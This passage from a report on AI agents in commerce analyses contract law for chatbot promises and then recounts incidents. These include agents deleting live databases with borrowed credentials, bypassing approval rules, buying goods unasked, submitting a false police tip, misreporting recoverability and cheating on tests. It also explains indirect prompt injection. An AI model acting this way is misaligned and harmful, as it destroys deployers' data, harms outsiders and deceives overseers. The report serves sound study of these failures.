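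For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given an average price of about $20. An Opus agent sold one broken bicycle for $65 and a Haiku agent sold it to the same person for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

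The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. These were volunteers trading cheap items with colleagues, and a company's purchasing department might check prices more closely.

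But Anthropic could see the $27 difference on the bicycle only because it had sold the same bicycle more than once. A retailer sells each sofa only once, so it would have no second sale to compare.

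## When does an AI system's promise bind the organisation?

Contract law determines whether an organisation has to keep a promise made by its AI system. A customer is much better off if she can prove a contract than if she can prove only that the system gave her a wrong answer. With a contract, she doesn't have to show that the organisation was careless or that she would have acted differently if she had known the truth, and she can claim the value of what the organisation promised her.

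The sofa customer's right to return the sofa ran out on day 30, so a promise on day 45 can't cause her to miss the deadline. If she relies on it, she loses at most the cost of hiring a van. A claim for negligent misrepresentation would get her that cost, while a contract would entitle her to £900 in exchange for the sofa.

### Contracts made by machines

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. Common-law courts judge both by what a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood, whatever the company privately intended.

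Machines were fairly easy to fit into contract law. *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English Court of Appeal case, concerned a car park where a machine issued tickets and no attendant was present. Lord Denning held that the owner made an offer by holding the car park out as open, and that the driver accepted it by driving up to the machine. The contract could therefore form without anyone at the car park knowing that the driver was there.

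The car park's machine could make only the offer its owner had chosen, but a language model can make offers that nobody chose. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, cite the legal scholar James Toomey, who argues that an AI agent can no more intend to make a contract than a cloud that happens to form words can intend a message. This is a good objection to treating the software as a party to the contract, but a weaker one to holding the retailer to the promise, because the promise came from an assistant that the retailer had put on its website to answer customers.

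### Statutes on electronic agents

Legislators dealt with contracts made without a human decision long before language models. Every American state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. The Massachusetts version, in the Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A person can also make a contract with an electronic agent by freely doing something that she knows, or has reason to know, will cause it to complete the deal.

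The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, in the section of the U.S. Code headed *General rule of validity* (2010). The Act's definition of an electronic agent, reproduced by OpenJurist, covers a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing the action or response at the time. The furniture retailer's assistant fits that definition.

E-SIGN and UETA remove only one objection to a contract, that no human took part. E-SIGN protects the contract only if the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and other law has to settle whether it is. UETA leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. Its drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool and reasoned that the intention a contract requires comes from how people program and use it. They assumed that the tool would stay within its programming, but recognised that software might come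 to learn and write its own instructions, and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if it did.

South Africa's *Electronic Communications and Transactions Act* (2002) does more to settle who is responsible. Under section 20, a party that uses an electronic agent is "presumed to be bound" by the agreement it makes, whether or not that party reviewed the terms. The other party is bound only if a person on its side could have reviewed the terms beforehand. A customer who makes a serious typing error can also escape the agreement if the system gave her no chance to correct it. To do so, she must report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited.

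Section 20 does not protect a company in this way when its own system makes the error. The company's best hope is section 25, which treats an automated message as the company's own unless someone proves that the system "did not properly execute" its programming. According to Ramages, Beretta and Brink in *The agentic shift*, the organisation must prove this.

It is unclear how this exception applies to a language model. Suppose the retailer's standing instructions forbid refunds after 30 days and the assistant promises one anyway. If those instructions are part of its programming, the system failed to execute them and the retailer may have a defence. But if the programming is only the code that runs the model, the system worked properly, because it took in text and produced a likely reply. The second reading makes more sense, because under the first a company could escape its assistant's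 promises by writing a private instruction against them.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators. The Model Law has no force in a country that hasn't enacted it. It expressly covers systems whose output is unpredictable. Under article 7, an automated action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result is not enough reason to deny that attribution. To identify the user, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, and what is usual in the trade.

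The guide distinguishes attribution from liability. If a court attributes the £900 promise to the retailer, it still has to decide under ordinary contract law whether the retailer owes the money.

Businesses that trade through automated systems can also agree in advance to whom the systems' actions are attributed, whereas a customer chatting with a shop has no such agreement. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute had not approved when the draft appeared in May.

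### Tool or agent?

Lawyers have two main explanations of why an AI system's words might bind its deployer. Under the first, the tool account, the system is equipment, and whatever it sends out is the deployer's own statement. UNCITRAL's guide takes this view, describing automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

*Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about bots that collect web pages for AI companies, on the grounds that bots do only what their deployers program them to do. That may be true of a simple web crawler, but a language model can promise a refund that its deployer told it not to give. The better reason, given in UNCITRAL's guide, is that a business using an automated system in its trade takes the risk of what the system produces.

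On the agency account, the law treats the system like a clerk with apparent authority. Software can't strictly be an agent, but apparent authority depends on what the deployer shows the customer, so a court could apply the idea by analogy without finding any agreement between the deployer and the software.

Ramages and colleagues think South African courts may hold a company to its AI system's promise if the company has weak controls or has tacitly accepted what the system produces. In *Liability and agentic AI*, Lander & Rogers is more cautious about Australian law and expects the answer to depend on the facts of each case.

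The two accounts usually agree, but not always:

| What happens | Tool account | Agency account |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant promises £900 despite a private limit of £500 | The retailer has made the promise | The retailer has to keep the promise, because the customer couldn't know about the limit |
| The assistant adds, "I am authorised to make exceptions" | The retailer has given her that assurance, which helps her | The assurance adds little, because apparent authority has to come from the retailer's own words or conduct |
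| The returns assistant agrees to sell her the delivery van | The retailer has agreed, unless she should have realised that it was an error | The retailer has not agreed, because it did nothing to suggest that a returns assistant could sell vans |
| A notice she has read states that only staff can approve late refunds | The retailer has made two conflicting statements, and a court has to read them together | The retailer has not agreed, because she knew about the limit |

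Language models readily produce claims about their own authority, as New York City's chatbot did, so these claims are likely to cause disputes.

The agency account can also leave a customer with nobody to claim against if she can't show apparent authority. A human agent who exceeds his authority may have to compensate her himself, but software has no money. The tool account avoids this problem and fits the statutes better, but taken literally it would commit a company to anything its software wrote. It therefore depends heavily on the rules about mistake and unbelievable offers.

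### The Hangzhou ruling

A Chinese court has considered both explanations and found that neither applied. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions. The chatbot described a campus that the university did not have, and repeated the claim when he challenged it. When he produced evidence, it said it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan, arguing that the false information had misled him and that the promise was binding.

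The court dismissed the claim and neither side appealed. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the decision to January 2026. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates it to December 2025, citing an announcement the court published on 29 December. The judgment was not public when that article appeared in February.

The court held that AI has no legal personality in Chinese law, so the chatbot could not make a binding promise of its own. It then considered whether the promise was the developer's. It found that the chatbot was not the developer's agent, representative or messenger, and saw no evidence that the developer had used it as a programmed tool to communicate a decision to pay compensation. It also held that the user could not reasonably treat the promise as the developer's commitment, given how people generally regard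 such systems and how uncertain their output is.

The claim about false information failed on both fault and loss. The court classified the chatbot as a service, which meant that the strict liability for defective products did not apply and the user had to prove fault. It set out what it expected of the developer:

- Developers have stricter duties to review illegal or harmful content, but they do not have to guarantee that every answer is accurate.
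- They must tell users prominently about the system's limits. This developer had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface.
- They must take the technical measures that are usual in the industry, and do more for services such as healthcare or counselling. This developer had completed the required security assessments and produced evidence of several layers of safeguards.

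The developer had met these duties, so it was not at fault. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the court also found the false information had not affected the user's later decisions. He would therefore have had difficulty proving loss even if the developer had been careless.

Liang concludes that AI cannot act as an agent or representative in China, and that promises it invents do not bind the companies that provide it. That may be too broad, because according to CTILS, the court based its finding about the developer on the specific circumstances of the case. A company that deliberately sets up an assistant to tell customers whether they will get a refund is using it to communicate the company's decisions, so the company might well be bound by what the assistant promises.

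### Comparing Hangzhou with *Moffatt*

The Hangzhou court and the Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* both rejected the idea that a chatbot is a separate legal person. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot said, whereas the Hangzhou court concluded that the promise in its case could not be legally attributed to anyone.

The companies' different relationships with their users explain much of this. Air Canada's chatbot was on the airline's own website and answered customers' questions about fares the airline set. The Chinese developer's chatbot answered questions on almost any subject, and the user had asked it about a university the developer did not run. Under the Model Law's test, Air Canada used its chatbot for the purpose of explaining fares, but nothing suggests that the Chinese developer used its chatbot to settle compensation claims.

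A general chatbot can become a customer channel when the conversation is about the developer's own business. Suppose a subscriber asks the developer's chatbot whether she can get this month's fee refunded, and it answers yes. She is asking the company about its own charges through its product, so her position is much closer to Moffatt's than to the Hangzhou user's.

But *Moffatt* gives her little support if she wants to enforce the answer as a contract, because the tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation and did not have to consider whether a chatbot's promise could form a contract. Unlike the Hangzhou user, Moffatt had lost money by relying on the chatbot's answer.

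### Offers too good to be true

A customer can't enforce a promise she knew was a mistake, even if the promise is legally the company's own. In some legal systems, she also can't enforce it if she should have known. The visitor who talked a Chevrolet dealership's assistant into agreeing to sell an SUV for a dollar could hardly claim to have believed the offer was genuine.

Genuine pricing errors have caused the same problem without AI. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), buyers ordered 1,606 laser printers from a Singapore website that had priced them at S$66 instead of S$3,854. The Court of Appeal held that the contracts were void because the buyers knew about the mistake.

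Article 8 of the Model Law is an optional rule for unexpected actions by automated systems. Under it, the other party can't rely on an action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

The company may have trouble with its half of the test, because AI assistants are now well known for inventing policies and giving in to persistent customers. Blycha and colleagues argue similarly about negligence that published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable, so a deployer can't use its system's unpredictability as an excuse. The company could reply that the test in UNCITRAL's guide concerns the particular action, and that it had no reason to expect this assistant to make this promise.

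### When both sides use software

The leading case on mistakes in contracts made between computer programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the orders on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program to match, so the program could no longer read prices from other exchanges. Very few orders were left on Quoine's exchange.

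B2C2, another trader, used software that based its prices on the orders already on the exchange. Its designer had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, so that the software could keep running when there were too few orders. Two customers had borrowed ether from the exchange, Quoine. Quoine's software calculated that they might be unable to repay it and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's, about 250 times the market rate.

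In 13 trades on 19 April, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won at trial and on appeal.

Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 couldn't enforce the trades. But no person on either side had known about them when they happened. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so the majority of the court looked at what the programmer had known.

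WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that Quoine needed to show that the programmer knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage of this. The programmer's state of mind was relevant from the writing of the program until the trade. The Singapore Law Review notes that the rule therefore also covers someone who finds out about a likely mistake later and leaves the software running to exploit it. B2C2's programmer had neither written the program to exploit a mistake nor left it running to do so.

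One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have let a court set the contract aside if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances. Article 8 of the Model Law seems closer to his view, because it takes account of what the other party should have known.

The majority's test is difficult to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose the offer. The test is also unnecessary when the customer is a person, since the court can ask what she knew, but it could matter when she sends an AI agent to shop for her. If she tells the agent to look for assistants that give discounts by mistake, she would probably lose under either test, because she set out to exploit mistakes. If she only asks for a good price and the agent gets her the £900 sofa for £90, she might keep the bargain under the majority's test but lose it under Mance's.

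### Notices that deny authority

A deployer can try to avoid these disputes by telling customers that its assistant has no power to make promises, but it needs to tell them before the agreement is made. In *Thornton*, a car park's ticket referred to conditions limiting the owner's liability. The machine issued the ticket after the driver had accepted the offer, so the conditions came too late. A retailer would have the same problem if its disclaimer first appeared in the email confirming the refund.

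A notice such as "Only our staff can approve refunds after 30 days" makes clear to the customer that the assistant has no authority to approve a late refund. A general warning that the assistant can make mistakes is little help to the shop, because employees make mistakes too and their promises can still bind it.

A clause deep in the website's terms is much less useful than a notice beside the chat. Customers rarely read such clauses, and Lander & Rogers point out that unfair-terms law limits how far a business can protect itself by contract when dealing with consumers. The retailer's conduct can also weaken the notice. If the assistant regularly agrees to late refunds and the retailer regularly pays them, customers have good reason to think the notice no longer applies.

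### The EU duty to disclose AI

Some customers don't know they are dealing with software. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The duty doesn't apply where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Under the Act's timetable, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

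The duty to disclose falls on the "provider", which under the Act can include a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A furniture retailer that commissions an assistant and puts its own brand on it may therefore be responsible for the disclosure. If Cursor's "Sam" emailed a customer in the EU today without an AI label, the provider would probably be in breach.

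Article 50 has no rule about contracts, so an assistant labelled as it requires can still make a binding promise. But the label may affect what a court thinks a customer could reasonably believe. In the Hangzhou case, the user could not rely on the promise partly because AI output is uncertain. A customer who thinks she is writing to an employee has more reason to assume that the person replying has the authority to promise a refund.

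### The retailer's £900 promise

Suppose English law applies. On day 45 the assistant tells the sofa customer that the retailer will refund her £900 if she returns the sofa that week, and she agrees. The only warning on the page is that the assistant can make mistakes.

The message names a sum and a condition, so a reasonable customer would take it as an offer. English law also requires her to give something in return for the promise, known as *consideration*, and she is giving back the sofa. (If the assistant had simply promised her a £50 voucher as an apology, the promise would probably fail at this point.)

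The promise is also the retailer's on both accounts. On the tool account, the assistant's words are the retailer's own because the retailer uses it to deal with returns. On the agency account, the promise is the retailer's because the retailer put the assistant where customers ask about refunds, and the customer cannot see the assistant's private instructions.

The retailer's best remaining argument is mistake, but it isn't strong. A full refund 15 days late is generous, but shops sometimes make exceptions, so even if the customer knew about the 30-day limit, she could reasonably have thought the retailer was making one for her.

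The retailer therefore probably has to pay, though English courts have not yet ruled on this. If it refuses and she keeps the sofa, her loss is again £900 minus the sofa's resale value.

Suppose the facts are the same, except that she has read this notice above the chat box: "The assistant cannot agree to refunds after 30 days. Our staff can, and will confirm by email." On the agency account, she knows that the assistant has no authority to make this promise. On the tool account, the retailer has told her how to treat the assistant's messages, and a reasonable customer would wait for the email. On either account, there is probably no contract. If she hires a van before the email arrives, she will have trouble recovering even that cost, because the notice makes it unreasonable to rely on the assistant's promise.

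## How do systems that carry out transactions go wrong?

When AI agents act for an organisation, many of their failures would be harmless if somebody had to read the output first. An agent that misreads a request, meets an obstacle or finds a password it should not use can then buy or delete something before anyone checks.

### PocketOS

In one of the best-documented cases, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS on Friday 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor's, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Some later reports confuse the two dates. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production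 Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday.

Crane describes the following sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, and came across a credential that did not match.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, or unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It needed a key to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The key was a token for sending commands to Railway, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains.
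4. The agent sent one command with the token. Railway's system asked for no confirmation and deleted the volume, which held the live data. This took nine seconds.
5. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they went too. The newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had joined PocketOS in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later it could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered it, as Tom's Hardware's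 *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports.

### How much of Crane's account others confirm

Most of what is public about the task and the agent's instructions comes from Crane, an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms the central facts. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume. Railway's API, the interface through which software sends Railway commands, carried out the deletion at once and offered no way to undo it. A person using Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

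In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread from before the dispute, another customer asks Railway to recover a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applies only to deletions made through the website.

Railway disagrees with Crane about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token had complete power over an account. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also offered narrower tokens, including one limited to a single project, and PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. He also says Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. The recovery supports him on this, though the copies didn't help rental staff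 on Saturday morning.

The agent's explanation of its actions drew the most attention, but it is probably the least reliable part of the story. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be sceptical because some of the details came from the chatbot. A language model asked why it broke a rule will usually produce a plausible reason, whether or not that reason influenced the command it sent, so the command itself is much better evidence than the explanation. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time of the recovery.

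### Borrowed access and unwelcome obstacles

PocketOS never gave its agent permission to delete volumes, but the agent could delete them because it could read a file that contained a key. A deployer that lists only the tools it has connected will therefore underestimate what its agent can do. If the furniture retailer removes the refund tool but leaves the payment system's key in a folder the assistant can search, the assistant may still be able to issue refunds.

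The agent also treated a mismatched credential as something to get past. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's term for this behaviour, "persistence". It means that a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction when it should stop. Some persistence is necessary, because a coding agent that gave up at every error message would be useless. But an error message can report either a fault the agent should fix or a restriction it should respect, and the text may not show which. "Access denied", for example, might mean that a password has expired or that somebody wants the agent kept out.

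Amazon had a similar failure in December 2025. Wang and colleagues report that its coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Kiro took down a service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in mainland China for about thirteen hours.

In a public statement in February 2026, Amazon disputed press coverage that blamed AI for the outage. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It also stressed that only one service in one region was affected. In both accounts, the access was too broad. A person with the same access could have caused the outage, as Amazon says, but this is a poor defence of giving that access to software that works faster and is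 less likely to pause.

### A question taken as an order

The journalist asked Operator only to find cheap eggs, but it bought a dozen for about $31. People often phrase orders as questions, which gives a model trained on human conversation some basis for treating "Can you find me cheap eggs?" as a request to buy them. When a customer of the furniture retailer writes "Can I have a refund?", they may be asking about the policy or requesting £900.

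A wrong guess about what a customer means matters less when an assistant only answers questions, because she can correct it in her next message. Operator could also place orders, through an account with a saved payment card. OpenAI had designed it to ask for confirmation before ordering, and acknowledged that it had not done so in this case. The confirmation step depended on the same model that had misread the request. If the checkout had required the user's approval before charging the card, it would have stopped the purchase despite the misreading.

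### False reports

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze, when its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. Wang and colleagues report that the agent afterwards admitted having acted "without permission". It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version, but he tried it anyway and it worked.

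False reports of success can be harder to catch. After a long task, a model is most likely to end by saying that the task is done, even if it never called the tool or misread the tool's reply. Asking the agent to confirm is a weak check. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

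With payments, a false report of failure can be just as expensive. Suppose the retailer's assistant sends the £900 but the payment system's reply gets lost. If the assistant treats the payment as failed and sends it again, the customer gets £1,800. Engineers solved this problem long before AI agents existed, by having the payment system reject a second refund on the same order. This works because the check uses the payment system's own records rather than the assistant's account of what happened.

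### The missing barriers

| Incident | What the agent had to do | What it did | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, February 2025 | Find cheap eggs | Bought a dozen | A checkout that required the user's approval |
| Replit, July 2025 | Change nothing | Deleted the live database | A separate database for development, with no route to the live one |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Fix a bug | Took a cloud service offline | Narrower access of its own, so that the two-person rule still applied |
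| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine task in staging | Deleted the live database | A token that could only manage web domains |

PocketOS could also have recovered from the deletion easily if Railway had made it reversible. Railway made such deletions reversible within a week. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announces that customers can now undo deletions through the API for 48 hours.

A later case suggests how much difference this kind of barrier makes. Railway's own AI agent prepares destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect. In May 2026 a Railway customer complained in danniel-porto's *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (2026) that the agent had erased his data and created an empty volume in its place. An automated support reply pointed out that his screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", so neither had happened. The agent had apparently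 made much the same mistake as the one at PocketOS, but the customer lost no data.

An undo window only helps if someone notices the mistake in time. Crane noticed within ten minutes, but a retailer that reviews its refunds once a quarter would almost always miss a 48-hour window. Refunds are also harder to reverse than deletions, because the money is in someone else's account. The retailer could create a similar window by holding each refund for two days before sending it, but the delay would annoy customers who are entitled to their refunds.

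### Hostile text

Agents also read material that outsiders wrote, such as emails, web pages and invoices. A language model receives both this material and its instructions as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in a document and wait for the agent to read it. This attack, called *indirect prompt injection*, can make a system in the informing role give a false answer, or make one in the acting role use the access its deployer gave it to send money or data to the attacker.

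Models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant in tests by the security company Gray Swan, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, where success apparently means that at least one of 15 attempts worked. If the attempts were independent, each would have had about a 17% chance of success. The 94.3% figure is more relevant when an attacker can try repeatedly, for example by sending the retailer 15 emails.

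Gemini models did much worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's in Gray Swan's separate test of whether agents cheat when no one is attacking them. A deployer choosing a model would need to look at both results.

### Harm to people who never used the system

Kiro's outage cut people off from an AWS service even though they had no dealings with Kiro. Anthropic disclosed several smaller cases of this kind on 9 October 2026. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting round a token or fee requirement to reach data. The models also used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies.

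The form that attracted the most attention belonged to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and included a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's submission, which included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of the killer.

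Anthropic's instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. Anyone writing such a list has to think of every harmful action in advance, and few people would have thought of this one. Blocking all submissions in software, or running the exercise on saved copies of the pages, would have required less foresight. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

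The tip did little damage because the website marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. But the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Until then, they had no reason to suspect that software had written it. A customer who gets a wrong refund knows which company to ring, but an outsider may not know that an AI system was involved.

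Developers can find these actions hard to trace too. In more serious incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests they had been told were simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which Anthropic identified in August and which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Most deployers keep far fewer records and have fewer people to search them.

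### Fifty steps

Agents often take dozens of steps to finish a job, so even a low error rate per step can matter. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* succeed is *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. At 99.9% it is about 95%.

The calculation is a useful warning, but it assumes that steps are independent, and real steps are not. Agents can also notice and repair some of their mistakes. If an agent corrects 80% of its errors before they matter, the failure rate in the example falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of a clean result rises to about 90%.

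Errors also come in clusters, as when an assistant answers every customer from one faulty page. If the retailer's agent reads the returns policy once for each batch of 50 refunds, and misreads it for one batch in 100, about 99% of its refunds are still right. But 99% of batches have no errors, compared with the 60% that the formula predicts.

One mistake can also make the next more likely. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake they have made stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. This makes runs that contain an error more damaging, but doesn't change the chance of a run with no errors.

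When several agents work together, they can also copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. *Reward hacking* here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, so the agents' errors were not independent.

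After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with no record of earlier work. The rate of repeat cheating there was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record. A company that has ten agents check one another's refunds should not treat their errors as independent and multiply their error rates together.

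The formula also treats every step as equally important. If an agent makes 49 lookups and one payment, a mistaken lookup does harm only if it affects the payment. A limit on the payment can therefore catch an error in any of the 49 lookups, if the error leads to a payment outside the limit.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes one of the most current public measurements of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

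| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be chance. Smaller differences could be, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

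The scenarios give an agent a normal job and a bad way of finishing it, which is a situation deployers should care about. PocketOS's staging task is an example. But many routine jobs offer no tempting shortcut, so the retailer can't read 0.8% as eight bad refunds in every thousand. The test also leaves out honest mistakes, such as refunding the wrong order, and it can't reflect the retailer's own tools, spending limits and instructions. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which is sensible but makes it harder for outsiders to judge how realistic the items are.

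Better instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 runs audited. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs when the instructions didn't mention cheating, and in 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more when told not to. Others stopped searching the web for published solutions and started probing the test's own infrastructure, which the researchers had also forbidden. The rates are probably higher than an office assistant's would be, because looking for unguarded routes is part of the skill in hacking challenges.

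Tests that remove safeguards also produce high failure rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines 43 runs in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

The choice of denominator matters even more. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety testing, gives a destructive-action rate of 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, in a stress test where the testers wrote the beginning of the model's response. It also reports that Anthropic's monitoring found models getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. The behaviours are not identical, but most of the gap probably comes from what each figure counts. The stress test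 counts only situations that invite destruction, while the monitoring counts every response, including thousands in which there was nothing to destroy.

Users' reports suggest that most incidents are minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints about agents from public posts. A language model sorted them by type and severity, rating 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% (121) as irreversible or critical. Destructive actions appeared in 622 complaints and misuse of credentials in 49, and the deletion at PocketOS involved both.

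## Who bears the loss from a transaction nobody wanted?

Suppose a shopper tells her own AI agent to buy a grey sofa for less than £1,000. If a thief steals her card and buys a sofa, she never authorised the payment. If her agent buys a £900 sofa that is too wide for her living room, it had authority to spend the money but bought the wrong thing. And if the agent sends a small shop so many requests while comparing prices that the shop's website goes down, the loss falls on a business outside the transaction. Payment law has detailed rules for card theft, but they are little help with the unsuitable sofa or the website failure.

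### Payments nobody authorised

When a thief uses someone's card, the bank or card issuer normally bears most of the loss. The law limits the customer's share:

| Rules | Most a consumer can lose | Business customers |
|---|---|---|
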